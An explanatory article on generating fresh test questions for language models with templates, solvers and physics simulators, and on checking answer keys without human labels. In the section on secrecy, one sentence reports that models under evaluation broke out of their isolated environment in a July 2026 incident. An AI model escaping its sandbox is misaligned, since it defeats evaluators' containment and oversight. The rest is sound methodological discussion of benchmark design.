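# Generating fresh test questions with simulators and scientific models, and checking the answers without human labels

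## Why tests are generated afresh, and the argument for it

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are fixed lists. Their creators collect a few hundred or a few thousand questions, record the right answers and publish the set, and every later model gets the same questions. For example, MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs from public software projects, each with automatic tests that a correct fix must pass.

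Some researchers write a program, called a generator, that makes up new test questions on demand and works out the answers itself. They do this mainly because fixed questions leak. Depending on the subject, the generator may use plain arithmetic, a solver (a program that searches for every answer meeting a set of conditions) or a simulator (a program that computes how a system behaves from equations or rules and starting conditions). People still have to write the generator, but they do not have to label each answer.

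### How fixed questions reach training data

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers leak into a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending to cheat. In *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues point out that evaluators publish benchmarks on the internet for transparency, while developers gather as much of the internet as they can for training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues mention one channel, public code repositories that store benchmark problems next to their official solutions.

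Outsiders can seldom check whether a model was trained on the test questions, because most companies keep their training data private. Olmo 3 is an exception, because its makers publish its training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that this data contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word, even though the Olmo team had filtered it. The team has since corrected the error. Filters do worse with reworded copies, since they mostly look for matching strings of text. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filtering methods on the reworded duplicates they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

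A high score on a leaked test may reflect recall rather than skill. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated questions correctly, even though mathematical skill can't supply the missing text. It completed none of the truncated questions from a newer test.

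Much larger models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February 2026. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could, for some tasks, reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. In one task, the tests demanded a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 still mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and matched it to the correct release of the software.

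### Secrecy, replacement and generation

Keeping the questions, or at least the answers, secret gives only partial protection. As Chen and colleagues note, it also prevents outsiders from verifying the results or studying the errors, so everyone depends on whoever holds the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks into five types according to the remedy that each one defeats, and concludes that a private test set stops only the most direct type, where the question itself enters the training data. For example, if a laboratory writes a private genetics test from published case reports, the test may never leak, but the case reports were already on the web. Training data may also include the outcome that a question asks the model to predict, or so many questions of the same pattern that a new one poses no new problem. A model with access to files or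 the web may also find the answer during the test, and in one incident in July 2026, models under evaluation broke out of their isolated environment.

The five types work better as a list of concerns than as a tool for measurement. When two outside coders applied the scheme to 29 documents, their median agreement across the variables was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about when a variable applied.

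Other evaluators replace their questions regularly. LiveCodeBench keeps collecting programming problems from three contest sites and takes account of their release dates, so that an evaluator can test a model on problems newer than its training data (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026). LiveBench draws new questions from recent papers, news articles and datasets (*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, 2026). Somebody has to keep doing this work, because models trained after a batch is published may have seen its questions. Recent questions may also not be new, since contests reuse old problems. Changing the questions also makes results harder to compare. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) recommends fixed benchmarks for comparing methods under stable conditions and changing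 ones for judging the latest models, where contamination is the greater worry.

With a generator, an evaluator can produce questions on the day of the test instead of waiting for new real-world material. Results are also easier to compare, because a generator's random choices are fixed by a number called the seed. The same seed and settings give the same questions, so a second laboratory can rebuild a test exactly. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, stores a seed with every question for this purpose and uses no human annotators to produce answers.

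A public generator also gives developers unlimited practice questions. They already use such programs to train models. *RLVE* (2025), for example, packages a question template, a problem generator and an automatic verifier together as a training environment. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can discover the hidden workings of small invented systems, guards against this by generating its final test questions from a secret key (in the sense of a password) that its makers never distribute. The training and development questions come from separate keys, and every model faces the same final questions.

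### One question from start to finish

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of the same name with more than 100 question generators. In a simple example from the library's documentation, a user asks for ten leg-counting questions with seed 42. The generator uses the seed to sample the details of the first question, one sea slug and one deer. It adds up the legs, none for the slug and four for the deer, and stores 4 as the answer key for marking responses. It also puts the details into words, asking how many legs there are in total "if you have 1 sea slug, 1 deer".

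The model under test receives only the wording of the question. A program called a checker then decides whether the model's response is correct. In Reasoning Gym's example, the answer 4 earns a score of 1.0. The evaluator repeats this for the other questions and averages the scores, without a person reviewing any question or response.

Many puzzles have several right answers, and then a single stored answer will not do. Take the queens puzzle, where the player places n chess queens on an n-by-n board so that none attacks another. On a board of four by four there are two solutions, and a fair checker has to accept both. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, handle this as follows:

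1. The program chooses parameters, such as the size of the board, and a random seed, and produces a problem p from them.
2. A solver computes S(p), the set of all correct solutions. If the set is empty, the program drops the problem.
3. The program words the problem as a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns a response r.
4. A parser extracts the final answer from r. The model gets one point if that answer belongs to S(p) and none otherwise.

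The parameters in step 1 must keep the answer short enough for the model to write out in full. Moving n disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Srivastava and colleagues estimate about 12 tokens (word fragments) per move, so eight disks need about 3,060 tokens for the moves alone. A model that ran out of tokens would fail for a reason unrelated to its reasoning ability, so the program shrinks the problem until the answer fits.

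### The argument in four premises

An evaluator who reports a score from such a test, and draws a conclusion about the model from it, relies on an argument of this form:

- **Premise 1 (novelty).** The model cannot have met this question or its answer.
- **Premise 2 (key).** The stored answer is correct for the question as worded.
- **Premise 3 (marking).** The checker accepts right responses and rejects wrong ones.
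- **Premise 4 (relevance).** Success on these questions is evidence of the ability we care about.
- **Conclusion.** The score measures that ability, and nobody had to label the answers.

All four premises have to hold, and good evidence for one does not support the others. The leg-counting questions show how easily one can fail while others hold. The third question that Reasoning Gym produces from seed 42 has one crab, two lobsters, one human, one cow and one bee, and the answer key is 42. That is correct only if the crab and each lobster have ten legs, claws included. Someone who counts only the eight walking legs gets 36, and the checker marks it wrong. The arithmetic is exact and the question may well be new, but the key depends on a convention that the question doesn't state, which is a problem for premise 2.

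Premise 3 would fail if a checker compared characters literally and rejected "four" where the key has "4". As for premise 4, few people care about counting legs for its own sake, so the questions matter only if success on them goes along with something else, such as keeping track of quantities in a longer problem. Checking the sums can't establish that.

The failures also affect the score in different ways. Questions that the model has already seen tend to raise it. Wrong answer keys and overly strict checkers mostly lower it, which makes a capable model look weak. When the questions lack relevance, the score can still be accurate, but it measures something other than what the evaluator reports.

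### The case that advocates make

*Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the argument most directly. It notes that models do markedly worse on well-known benchmarks when somebody reorders the answer options, rephrases the question or adds a distracting detail. A model with the understanding these tests are meant to certify should not do worse after such changes. The paper attributes the weakness to using fixed questions when developers train on the whole web, and argues that constructing a fixed set more carefully would not solve the problem. It proposes generating the questions at evaluation time, which removes contamination of individual questions "by construction". It concedes that generated tests have weaknesses too, but considers them tractable.

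The evidence is a little less specific than the conclusion, since a model might get a reworded question wrong either because it had memorised the original or because it makes reading errors that would affect unfamiliar questions too. Both explanations give the evaluator a reason to vary the questions, and the paper's argument mostly depends on that.

Srivastava and colleagues put an upper limit on the chance that a new question already appears in a model's training set. They give each task more than 10¹⁵ possible instances and assume that the training set contains fewer than 10¹² items. If a new question has at most one chance in 10¹⁵ of matching any given item, the chance that it matches at least one is below 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a thousand. This is convincing for an ordinary arithmetic task, and probably far too cautious, since such problems make up only a small part of any training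 set. But elsewhere they put two of their tasks, including the queens puzzle, at just over 10¹² instances, and for those the same calculation gives a limit of about 1, so it doesn't rule out a match. They also state that they rule out only memorisation of exact questions. They count a general method learned from similar problems as the ability they want to measure.

*RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when the supplied text does not support an answer, gives a more formal version of the argument. Let ε be the error that an evaluator will tolerate in the score, and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. A fixed benchmark then needs at least (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) questions, and the distortion from contamination must stay below ε. With both ε and δ at 0.05, the first condition requires about 2,950 questions. Adding questions does not help with the second condition,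 which gets harder to meet as training sets absorb the benchmark. A generator avoids this problem by drawing a fresh sample every time, and further samples are easy to produce. This is a good argument for premise 1, but it assumes that the answer keys and marking are sound, and it applies only to performance on the questions the generator produces, whether or not they are relevant.

Another argument for generated tests is that they save money and time. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes RIKER, which tests how well models find facts in collections of documents. RIKER generates the documents from facts chosen in advance, so the right answers exist before anyone asks a question. The evaluation ran to more than 21 billion tokens. According to the paper, human annotation on that scale would have been prohibitively expensive, and a judge model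 (a language model that marks another model's responses) would have been impractically slow.

Stojanovski and colleagues add that a generator lets the evaluator raise the difficulty as models improve, whereas a fixed list becomes too easy. On Reasoning Gym's code tasks, the 2025 model o3-mini scored 71.9% lower at the harder settings than at the easy ones. Stojanovski and colleagues also claim that no two generated instances are identical. This cannot be literally true of the leg-counting task, which uses small numbers of familiar animals and so must eventually repeat questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of what benchmarks measure, more modestly recommends generated tasks to help keep a benchmark up to date, alongside a reserve of unpublished questions and checks for contamination.

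Researchers have challenged all four premises. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) notes that a model may know the generator or the template even when the question is new. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audits robot benchmarks for faults in the simulator. OpenAI audited 138 often-failed SWE-bench Verified problems and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct repairs. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) objects that most public benchmarks are not grounded in any particular use.

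## Question templates with changeable parameters

Many generators work from templates. A template is a question with blanks, rules for filling them, and code that computes the answer. In the leg-counting task, the blanks are the animals and the number of each.

### The parts of a template

An exercise from introductory mechanics shows what this involves. Two masses hang from the ends of a rope that runs over a pulley, and the heavier one pulls the lighter one up. As a template, the exercise consists of:

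- two parameters, the heavier mass m₁ and the lighter mass m₂
- a range for each, whole numbers of kilograms from 1 to 20
- a constraint, m₁ > m₂
- the wording: "Masses of m₁ kg and m₂ kg hang from a light rope over an ideal pulley. Taking g = 9.81 m/s², find their acceleration."
- code that computes a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

An ideal pulley has no mass and no friction. Gravity pulls the rope one way with force m₁g and the other way with force m₂g, and the difference accelerates both masses together. Newton's second law therefore gives an acceleration of (m₁ − m₂)g/(m₁ + m₂). If the generator draws 12 kg and 8 kg, the answer is 9.81 × 4/20, or about 1.96 m/s².

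Without the constraint, the generator would sometimes draw equal masses, which don't move, or a "heavier" mass that was the lighter one, which would give a negative acceleration. That would be a small nuisance here, but in other templates a missing constraint makes the answer wrong. For example, if a block on a slope of angle θ with friction coefficient μ slides, it accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ). On a gentle, rough slope this formula gives a negative number, as if the block slid uphill, but the block stays still. The code runs without an error, so the template's author has to know where the formula stops applying and exclude those cases, here by requiring tan θ > μ.

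When unsuitable cases are hard to describe in advance, the generator can build a complete candidate, test it and discard it if it fails. *MindTopo* tests its spatial puzzles this way, rejecting ambiguous or unsolvable scenes and, where it matters, confirming that the relevant objects are visible in the picture. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) does the same for questions about debates in which a new argument can overturn a conclusion that seemed settled. Its generator first checks that a candidate contains the kind of conflict the task is about. A second program, the argumentation engine, then works out which claims survive, and the generator discards any candidate that fails either check.

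Rejection also affects how often different questions appear. If the pulley generator draws two masses at random and discards the pairs that break the constraint, the heavier mass will be 20 kg in 19 of the 190 remaining pairs and 2 kg in only one. An author who wanted light and heavy masses equally often would have to sample differently.

### Starting from the answer

A program can also choose the answer first and build a question around it, instead of picking the parameters and then computing the answer. The chosen answer is called a planted solution. This method is useful when a problem is easy to set but hard to solve. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which it already knows, although finding them from the product could take an enormous amount of computing. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*,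 ranks planted problems among the strongest ways to stop an AI system with web access from looking up the answer.

A question built from a planted answer may also have a second correct answer. A theorem rules this out for prime factors, but we have to check most other questions. Suppose we reverse the pulley exercise and plant 18 kg as the answer. We pair it with a 12 kg mass, compute an acceleration of g/5, and ask: "One mass is 12 kg and the masses accelerate at g/5. What is the other mass?" The planted answer is correct because (18 − 12)/(18 + 12) = 1/5, but 8 kg is also correct because (12 − 8)/(12 + 8) = 1/5. A program that tried every whole number from 1 to 20 would find both answers.

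If a question has more than one solution, the author can add a word to rule out the others (the other, *heavier* mass), discard the question, or accept any of the solutions. A Sudoku can also have several solutions, because a puzzle-maker usually starts from a full grid and erases cells, and may erase too many. Srivastava and colleagues accept any solution to the queens puzzle, but for puzzles that should have only one, they run a constraint solver to confirm that there is no second.

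Some of the tasks from Deveci and colleagues have too many possible answers to list. In one, the model has to change a debate so that a losing claim wins. The checker makes the change, recomputes the outcome and accepts the response if the claim now wins, even if the change differs from the one the generator planted. The planted solution is used only to show that the task is possible.

Sometimes nobody can check whether a question has a second correct answer. Abram discusses a test in which a program inserts an error into a published physics paper and the AI system has to find it. The paper may also contain real mistakes, and no solver exists to list them all, so a system that reports one would be marked wrong for a correct answer. A crudely planted error also lets a system find it while ignoring part of the problem. For example, a system could catch a flipped sign by checking the algebra,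 without understanding the physics. Abram therefore suggests planting errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, such as a formula applied outside the conditions where it holds.

### Counting questions and counting answers

The pulley template has 190 instances, one for each way to choose two different whole numbers from 1 to 20. These give only 127 distinct answers, one for each possible ratio of the masses. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by m₂ gives a = g(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the ratio m₁/m₂. The acceleration therefore depends only on the ratio, so 12 kg against 8 kg gives the same result as 3 kg against 2 kg.

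Some of these answers are more common than others. Ten pairs, from 2 and 1 kg up to 20 and 10 kg, have a ratio of two to one, and for all of them the answer is g/3, or 3.27 m/s². A model that always gave this answer would get just over 5% of the questions right. Another 96 answers each come from only one pair. Rounding further reduces the number of different answers. The accelerations range from about 0.25 to 8.88 m/s², so an answer key that keeps only one decimal place can contain at most 87 different answers.

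The author could ask for the tension in the rope instead, which is 2m₁m₂g/(m₁ + m₂). Doubling both masses doubles the tension, so pairs with the same ratio no longer share an answer. Some other pairs still do. For example, 12 and 6 kg produce the same tension as 20 and 5 kg.

If we want to know whether a model has seen this exact question before, the relevant count is the 190 possible questions, or more if the wording also varies. To work out how often a memorised or guessed number will be right, we need the 127 distinct answers and their frequencies. All 190 questions test the same short derivation, so by asking every one we could measure very precisely how reliably a model carries out that derivation, but not whether it can solve a different physics problem, such as one involving a spring.

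Published counts of instances can overstate the number of different questions. Srivastava and colleagues report more than 10¹⁵ instances per task, but their formula counts combinations of settings and seeds, and two seeds can produce the same question. For example, they report more than 10¹⁸ unique instances for their Tower of Hanoi task, which they describe as having 3 to 12 disks, peg labels drawn from 26 characters and random starting positions. On three pegs, n disks have 3ⁿ legal positions, because each disk can be on any peg and the order within a peg is forced. Adding these up for 3 to 12 disks gives 797,148 positions. Multiplying by the 15,600 ways to label three pegs with different letters gives about 12 billion questions with a fixed goal, far below 10¹⁸ unless the task's variations add a great deal more. Nearly all of the 12 billion differ from another question only in their labels.

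The simplest safeguard against duplicates is to compare the finished questions. *MindTopo* did this for its larger collection of 11,035 instances and found 2,250 that also appeared in the main test, plus five repeated inputs in a puzzle about swapping coloured blocks. It removed both groups before reporting results on the rest.

### Changing the surface, the numbers or the reasoning

A new instance can differ from an old one in ways that matter very differently for what the test measures. Starting from masses of 12 and 8 kg, with an acceleration of 1.96 m/s², we could make any of these changes:

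| Change | Example | New answer | New reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | The masses become buckets over a well | 1.96 (same) | No |
| Numbers, same ratio | 18 and 12 kg | 1.96 (same) | No |
| Numbers, new ratio | 13 and 5 kg | 4.36 | No |
| Reasoning | The pulley is a solid disc of 4 kg | 1.78 | Yes |

In the last row, the rope has to spin the pulley as well as move the masses. The solver needs an equation for rotation, which adds half the pulley's mass to the denominator of the formula. Someone who had memorised the usual pulley formula would answer correctly only when the pulley has no mass.

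Changing the numbers in a question takes little work, because the same code covers every version, which is probably why it is so common. For example, *ABench-Physics* (2025) combines 400 fixed physics problems with 100 parameterised ones, for which a program changes the numerical constants in a stored solution to produce a new question and answer. *ABench-Physics* describes this as a measure of how well a model adapts its physical modelling. That seems too strong, because the solution keeps the same form. A model that has the right equations for one version has them for all the others, so the new versions test whether it can apply those equations to different values.

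Changes to the reasoning take more work, since each needs its own derivation and code. *AlgoBench* (2026) automates some of this work for programming problems. It starts from an existing problem and generates variants that should need either a new algorithm or one whose running time grows differently with input size, so that remembering the original solution isn't enough. The benchmark has 598 accepted variants, each with a reference solution and a brute-force program that can check the solution's answers on small inputs by trying every possibility.

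*ASyMOB*, a collection of 35,368 problems in symbolic mathematics, alters each starting problem by changing its numbers, changing its symbols, and rewriting it in an equivalent form. Separating these changes makes the results easier to interpret, because a model that fails after an equivalent rewriting has a different weakness from one that fails when the numbers get longer.

### Radicals and incidentals

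Educational testers worked on much the same problem before language models existed. People who have seen a question can pass it on, and a patient who takes the same memory test twice may do better the second time just from having seen it. Testers responded with automatic item generation, in which a program produces test questions ("items") from a template, usually called an item model.

Their central distinction is between radicals, the features of a question that affect its difficulty, and incidentals, which can change without making it noticeably harder or easier. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* credits the psychologist Sidney Irvine with introducing the terms. The book usually cited for early work in the field is *Item Generation for Test Development*, a collection edited by Irvine and Kyllonen (2002).

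*Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) gives an example for eleven-year-olds. Ann has paid a certain amount to plant a square lawn at a certain price per square metre, and the pupil has to find the length of a side. The payment is $1,525, $1,600 or $1,675 and the price takes one of two values, so there are six versions. The program divides the payment by the price and takes the square root to get the answer. It computes the wrong options by adding 1 or 1.5 to the right answer or subtracting 1. The payment and the price are incidentals. In a second template the lawn may be circular, and then the question asks for the radius and the formula has to include π. Gierl and colleagues treat the shape as a radical. The template also needs a constraint linking two of its blanks, because a circular lawn has no side length.

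Calling a feature incidental is a hypothesis, which testers check by giving the questions to people. In *Towards a theory of algorithm-determined cognitive test construction* (1990), Irvine, Dann and Anderson gave young Army recruits four parallel versions of each of several generated tests and found the versions statistically equivalent. *Introducing a Computerized Figural Memory Test Based on Automatic Item Generation* (2020) describes another check, in which participants had one minute to memorise which of 20 frames surrounded which of 20 emblems. The radical was visual load, which the designers raised by making the shapes more alike, for instance by using the same emblem in several rotations. The pairings and positions were incidentals. In a pilot study, visual load explained most of the variation in difficulty, and versions with the same load differed comparatively little.

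Even simple incidentals can need constraints. In a test of memory for lists of numbers, the number of digits is a radical and the particular digits are meant to be incidental, but 222 is easier to remember than 957, so the designer may have to exclude numbers like 222. The pulley template has a similar weakness, because masses of 20 and 10 kg make the arithmetic easier than 19 and 13 kg.

This example also shows that a radical doesn't have to change the reasoning a question requires. Irvine's distinction is about difficulty, and longer numbers can make a question harder without changing the method. The classification also depends on who takes the test. A rewording that makes no difference to schoolchildren may matter to a language model, and a calculation that slows people down may be trivial for a model that can run code. Test designers therefore can't assume that a list of incidentals from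 research on people will apply to models.

Gierl and colleagues also distinguish between strong and weak theory. With a strong theory, designers understand how people solve a task well enough to predict a new question's difficulty from its features. According to Gierl and colleagues, few such theories exist, mostly for narrow skills such as mentally rotating shapes. With a weak theory, designers take an existing question that seems to work and vary its surface features, which is more practical but makes difficulty hard to predict or control. Most templates for AI models take this approach.

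### Sampling, answers and difficulty in current benchmarks

Templates came into wide use for language models before 2025, with projects such as DyVal, which generates mathematics and logic problems, and GSM-Symbolic, which turned existing school word problems into templates. Srivastava and colleagues built a new benchmark partly because, they argue, DyVal does not guarantee that each problem has either one solution or a complete list of solutions.

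SymPyBench applies the idea to physics on a larger scale. It has about 15,000 parameterised problems, each with a solution written as executable code. To make a new version, an evaluator chooses new values and runs the code to get the answer. The pulley template works the same way and has the same limits. The code can run with any values, but somebody has to make sure that the values are physically sensible and that the wording matches the code's assumptions.

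BeyondBench, by Srivastava and colleagues, has 44 algorithmic tasks. The 29 easy tasks include arithmetic, counting and simple statistics. The five medium tasks involve continuing number sequences, and the ten hard ones include Sudoku, the queens puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi. The medium and hard tasks have 117 variations in total.

For arithmetic, the program draws a list of 8 to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. For Sudoku, it leaves 30 to 50 cells empty, swaps digits and shuffles positions. It calculates the answers to sums and sorting tasks directly and uses constraint solvers for the puzzles. Another task asks which order of multiplying a chain of matrices takes the fewest operations. The program finds that minimum by dynamic programming, which solves small parts of the chain first and combines them. Every run in the reported experiments used seed 42, so anyone with the software and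 the same settings can regenerate the questions, including developers who want to train on them.

Difficulty depends mainly on size, which is the number of disks or cells, or the length of a list. To keep a problem within a model's token limit, the program repeatedly cuts the size by a fifth, rounding down, until the estimated length is at most 85% of the limit. One cut would reduce a Tower of Hanoi from 12 disks to 9, and its solution from 4,095 moves to 511. Models with different limits may therefore get puzzles of different sizes, which makes their scores harder to compare.

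Difficulty often rises as a template's parameters grow, but not as steadily as Srivastava and colleagues state. The models they tested in 2025 typically solved 80–90% of Sudokus on a four-by-four grid and under 10% on a nine-by-nine grid. But in cryptarithmetic, where each letter in a sum stands for a digit, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS improved from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Longer words were meant to make the puzzles harder, and nobody could have known from the template alone that they would have the opposite effect. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the extra structure may help, which is plausible because each additional column of letters rules out some of the possible digits.

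Abram recommends reporting a curve of scores against a difficulty parameter instead of a single average, which would make such reversals visible. Deveci and colleagues come close to this with 15 levels of increasingly complicated debates, though they describe the levels as richer in structure rather than calibrated for difficulty. The model Qwen3.5 27B completed 58.8% of the tasks in the first five levels and 26.2% in the last five. Another setting, separate from the levels, controls whether two conflicting arguments are compared by their last uncertain steps or by their weakest parts. The same model completed 50.1% of the tasks under the last-step rule and 28.5% under the weakest-part rule. A test that happened to draw mostly last-step questions would therefore make the model look considerably better at this kind of reasoning than a test with an even mixture would.

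## Turning a simulator run into a question with a known answer

To write a template, an author needs a formula for the answer. The formula for two masses on a pulley fits on one line. But if the lighter mass can also swing from side to side, there is no general formula for where the masses will be after three seconds. A simulator can still compute the answer from the forces, which are easy to write down. It calculates each object's acceleration from the current forces, updates the velocities and positions over a very short time step, and repeats. With steps of 0.005 seconds, three seconds of motion takes 600 repetitions.

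The same run contains the answers to many other questions. To find where the masses end up, the simulator has to compute their positions and velocities along the way, and it can also report the energies and the tension in the rope. An author can ask for any of these values at any moment in the run without deriving anything new. But many of the questions overlap. Momentum is mass times velocity, so a model that can find one can almost always find the other. Thousands of recorded numbers may describe a single physical situation.

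In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) describe Sim2Reason, a program that generates mechanics questions in this way. They use it mainly to train models, but it can also generate tests. In one example from an earlier preprint of the paper, a smooth, level table holds a wall, a moving block and two 1 kg blocks joined by a spring, among other objects. The model has to find the velocity of the second spring block after 5.44 seconds, and the simulator's answer is 0.8802 m/s. Solving this by hand would mean following a series of collisions and the oscillation of the spring.

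### Building a scene from parts

Objects thrown together at random seldom make a sensible physics problem. Sim2Reason therefore builds its scenes in a small special-purpose language with three levels:

- A body is a basic component, such as a block, a pulley or a rocket. There are 14 types, each with its own adjustable parameters. A sphere has a radius and a mass, for example, while a sloping plane has only an angle.
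- An entity is a group of bodies in an arrangement that makes physical sense, such as a block hanging from a fixed pulley. It has set points where it can connect to other entities.
- A scene is a random selection of entities, connected at those points.

Each type of body comes with a piece of code for MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates moving and colliding objects, and a fill-in-the-blank sentence describing the body. The program assembles the code into a simulation and the sentences into a description. Since both use the same specification, the masses and angles in the description should match those in the simulation, which supports premise 2. But a mistake in one sentence or piece of code will recur in every scene that uses it.

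Prabhudesai and colleagues randomize only features that affect the motion. The program varies the mass of a hanging block but not the length of its string, which typically makes no difference until the block reaches the pulley, as it does sooner on a shorter string. New combinations of entities can change the reasoning as well as the numbers, for example when one of the masses hangs from a second, movable pulley. A template author would have to derive a new formula for each such arrangement, but the simulator handles all of them.

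### Recording a run and cutting it short

MuJoCo then runs the scene while the program records 18 kinds of quantities, including velocity, momentum, energy, friction and string tension. To make a question, the program picks a body, a quantity and a moment at random, and takes the answer from the recorded data.

Sometimes the run goes off course. A block may hit a pulley or slide off the edge of a plane, and the description doesn't cover what happens next. The program looks for such events by checking for spikes in acceleration. It takes a window of consecutive readings, from a_t to a_{t+w}, and computes their mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t. If any reading a_i in the window satisfies

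|a_i − μ_t| ≥ 5σ_t

the program cuts the record at time t and uses only the part before it. The threshold of 5 is adjustable, and a lower value would cut more runs.

Suppose the window holds 50 readings and our masses of 12 and 8 kg accelerate at 1.96 m/s² until the lighter one hits the pulley. When the window first reaches the impact, it contains 49 identical readings and one very different one. However large the jump, the odd reading is exactly √49 = 7 standard deviations from the mean, which is above the threshold of 5, so the program cuts the run. With a window of 25 readings, it would be only √24 ≈ 4.9 standard deviations away, and the program would miss the impact. In general, no reading in a window of n can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold of 5 needs a window of at least 26. The paper gives the threshold but not the window length.

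The rule therefore detects readings that stand out from their neighbours, whether or not an accident caused them. In very steady motion a slight jolt would end the record, but the rule might miss a real collision if a stiff spring was already making the acceleration swing widely. Planned collisions also cause spikes, so the program must make some exception for the Sim2Reason scenes that are meant to contain them, including the one with the spring blocks, but the paper doesn't explain how.

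### Three questions from one scene

Sim2Reason can word a question in three forms. Here they are for a 12 kg mass A and an 8 kg mass B, released from rest on our ideal pulley:

| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | How fast is A moving after 1 second? | 1.96 m/s |
| Reverse | B is 8 kg, and A is moving at 1.96 m/s after 1 second. What is the mass of A? | 12 kg |
| Symbolic | The masses are m_A and m_B, with A the heavier. How fast is A moving after time t? | gt(m_A − m_B)/(m_A + m_B) |

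For a numeric question, the program reads the answer from the record. For a reverse question, it gives the outcome and hides one parameter. The answer is the value of that parameter used in the run, which is a planted solution (see the previous section).

Answers to symbolic questions are harder to check, because a simulator produces numbers, not formulas. An evaluator can put the scene's values into the model's expression and compare the result with the recorded one, but a wrong formula can match once by coincidence. The expression gt(m_A − m_B)/20 also gives 1.96 m/s here, because the two masses add up to 20 kg. Trying other masses would expose the mistake. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a check of this kind for questions based on research papers, comparing formulas at random parameter values. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues,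 2026), a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, avoids symbolic answers by supplying values and asking for a number. It also supplies values for irrelevant quantities, so that the list doesn't reveal what the answer depends on. The symbolic form is only useful where a formula exists, and a simulator is least needed for those scenes.

### Reverse questions with several answers

The reverse question in the table has a second answer, 5.33 kg, just as the reversed exercise in the previous section had two answers. Adding that A moves downwards would leave only one.

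Other reverse questions can't be fixed. When a block slides from rest down a frictionless slope, its speed doesn't depend on its mass, so a question that gives the speed and asks for the mass has infinitely many answers, however good the simulator is. *Variational State-Dependent Inverse Problems in PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) surveys inverse problems, which work back from an outcome to its cause, and notes that some have infinitely many solutions even with exact data and a perfect model.

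*Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) says that an inverse problem may have no solution, several solutions, or an unstable solution, which changes a lot when the data change slightly. A question made from a simulator run has at least one solution, the value that produced the outcome, but that solution may still be unstable. For example, suppose B is 1 kg, A is heavier, and A's speed after one second is 8.9 m/s. The simulator used 20 kg for A, but any mass from about 19.4 to 21.8 kg gives a speed that rounds to 8.9 m/s.

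Prabhudesai and colleagues do not report checking reverse questions for a second solution. For one hidden mass, the program could do this by running the scene 20 times, once for each whole number of kilograms from 1 to 20. Two hidden masses would take 400 runs, and with a continuous range the program could test only a sample of values.

Alternatively, an evaluator can accept every answer that works. *SciDesignBench* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) does this for 520 design tasks in 14 scientific fields. In one field, the model has to choose the size and frequency of doses so that the drug's concentration in the blood reaches certain targets. The benchmark runs the proposed schedule through a simulator and accepts it if it meets the targets. van Dijk and Vrkic also try a simple baseline and a random search on each task to check that the task is neither trivial nor impossible. This approach suits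 design, where any solution that works will do, but it is less suitable when the aim is to find the actual cause of something.

*MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) uses a qualitative simulator, which works out how the parts of a mechanism affect each other without exact numbers and often produces several possible behaviours. Some of the paper's 1,120 questions test whether a model keeps all of those possibilities open instead of settling on one.

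An unclear reverse question can also be mistaken for a hard one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems from Chandra and colleagues. The other four agents also failed the one it missed, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues note that whoever creates such a problem starts with information that the solver lacks. They also concede that the solution "involves some play on the terms in the prompt". The failure is therefore weak evidence that these models are bad at reasoning backwards.

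### Filtering out shortcuts

A model may also reach the right number by ignoring part of the scene. Sim2Reason filters out questions that allow this shortcut. It simulates altered versions of the scene, each of which either removes one entity while keeping the rest connected or replaces a joint with a rigid connection. If any version gives the original answer, it discards the question. The filter removes about 15% of the questions.

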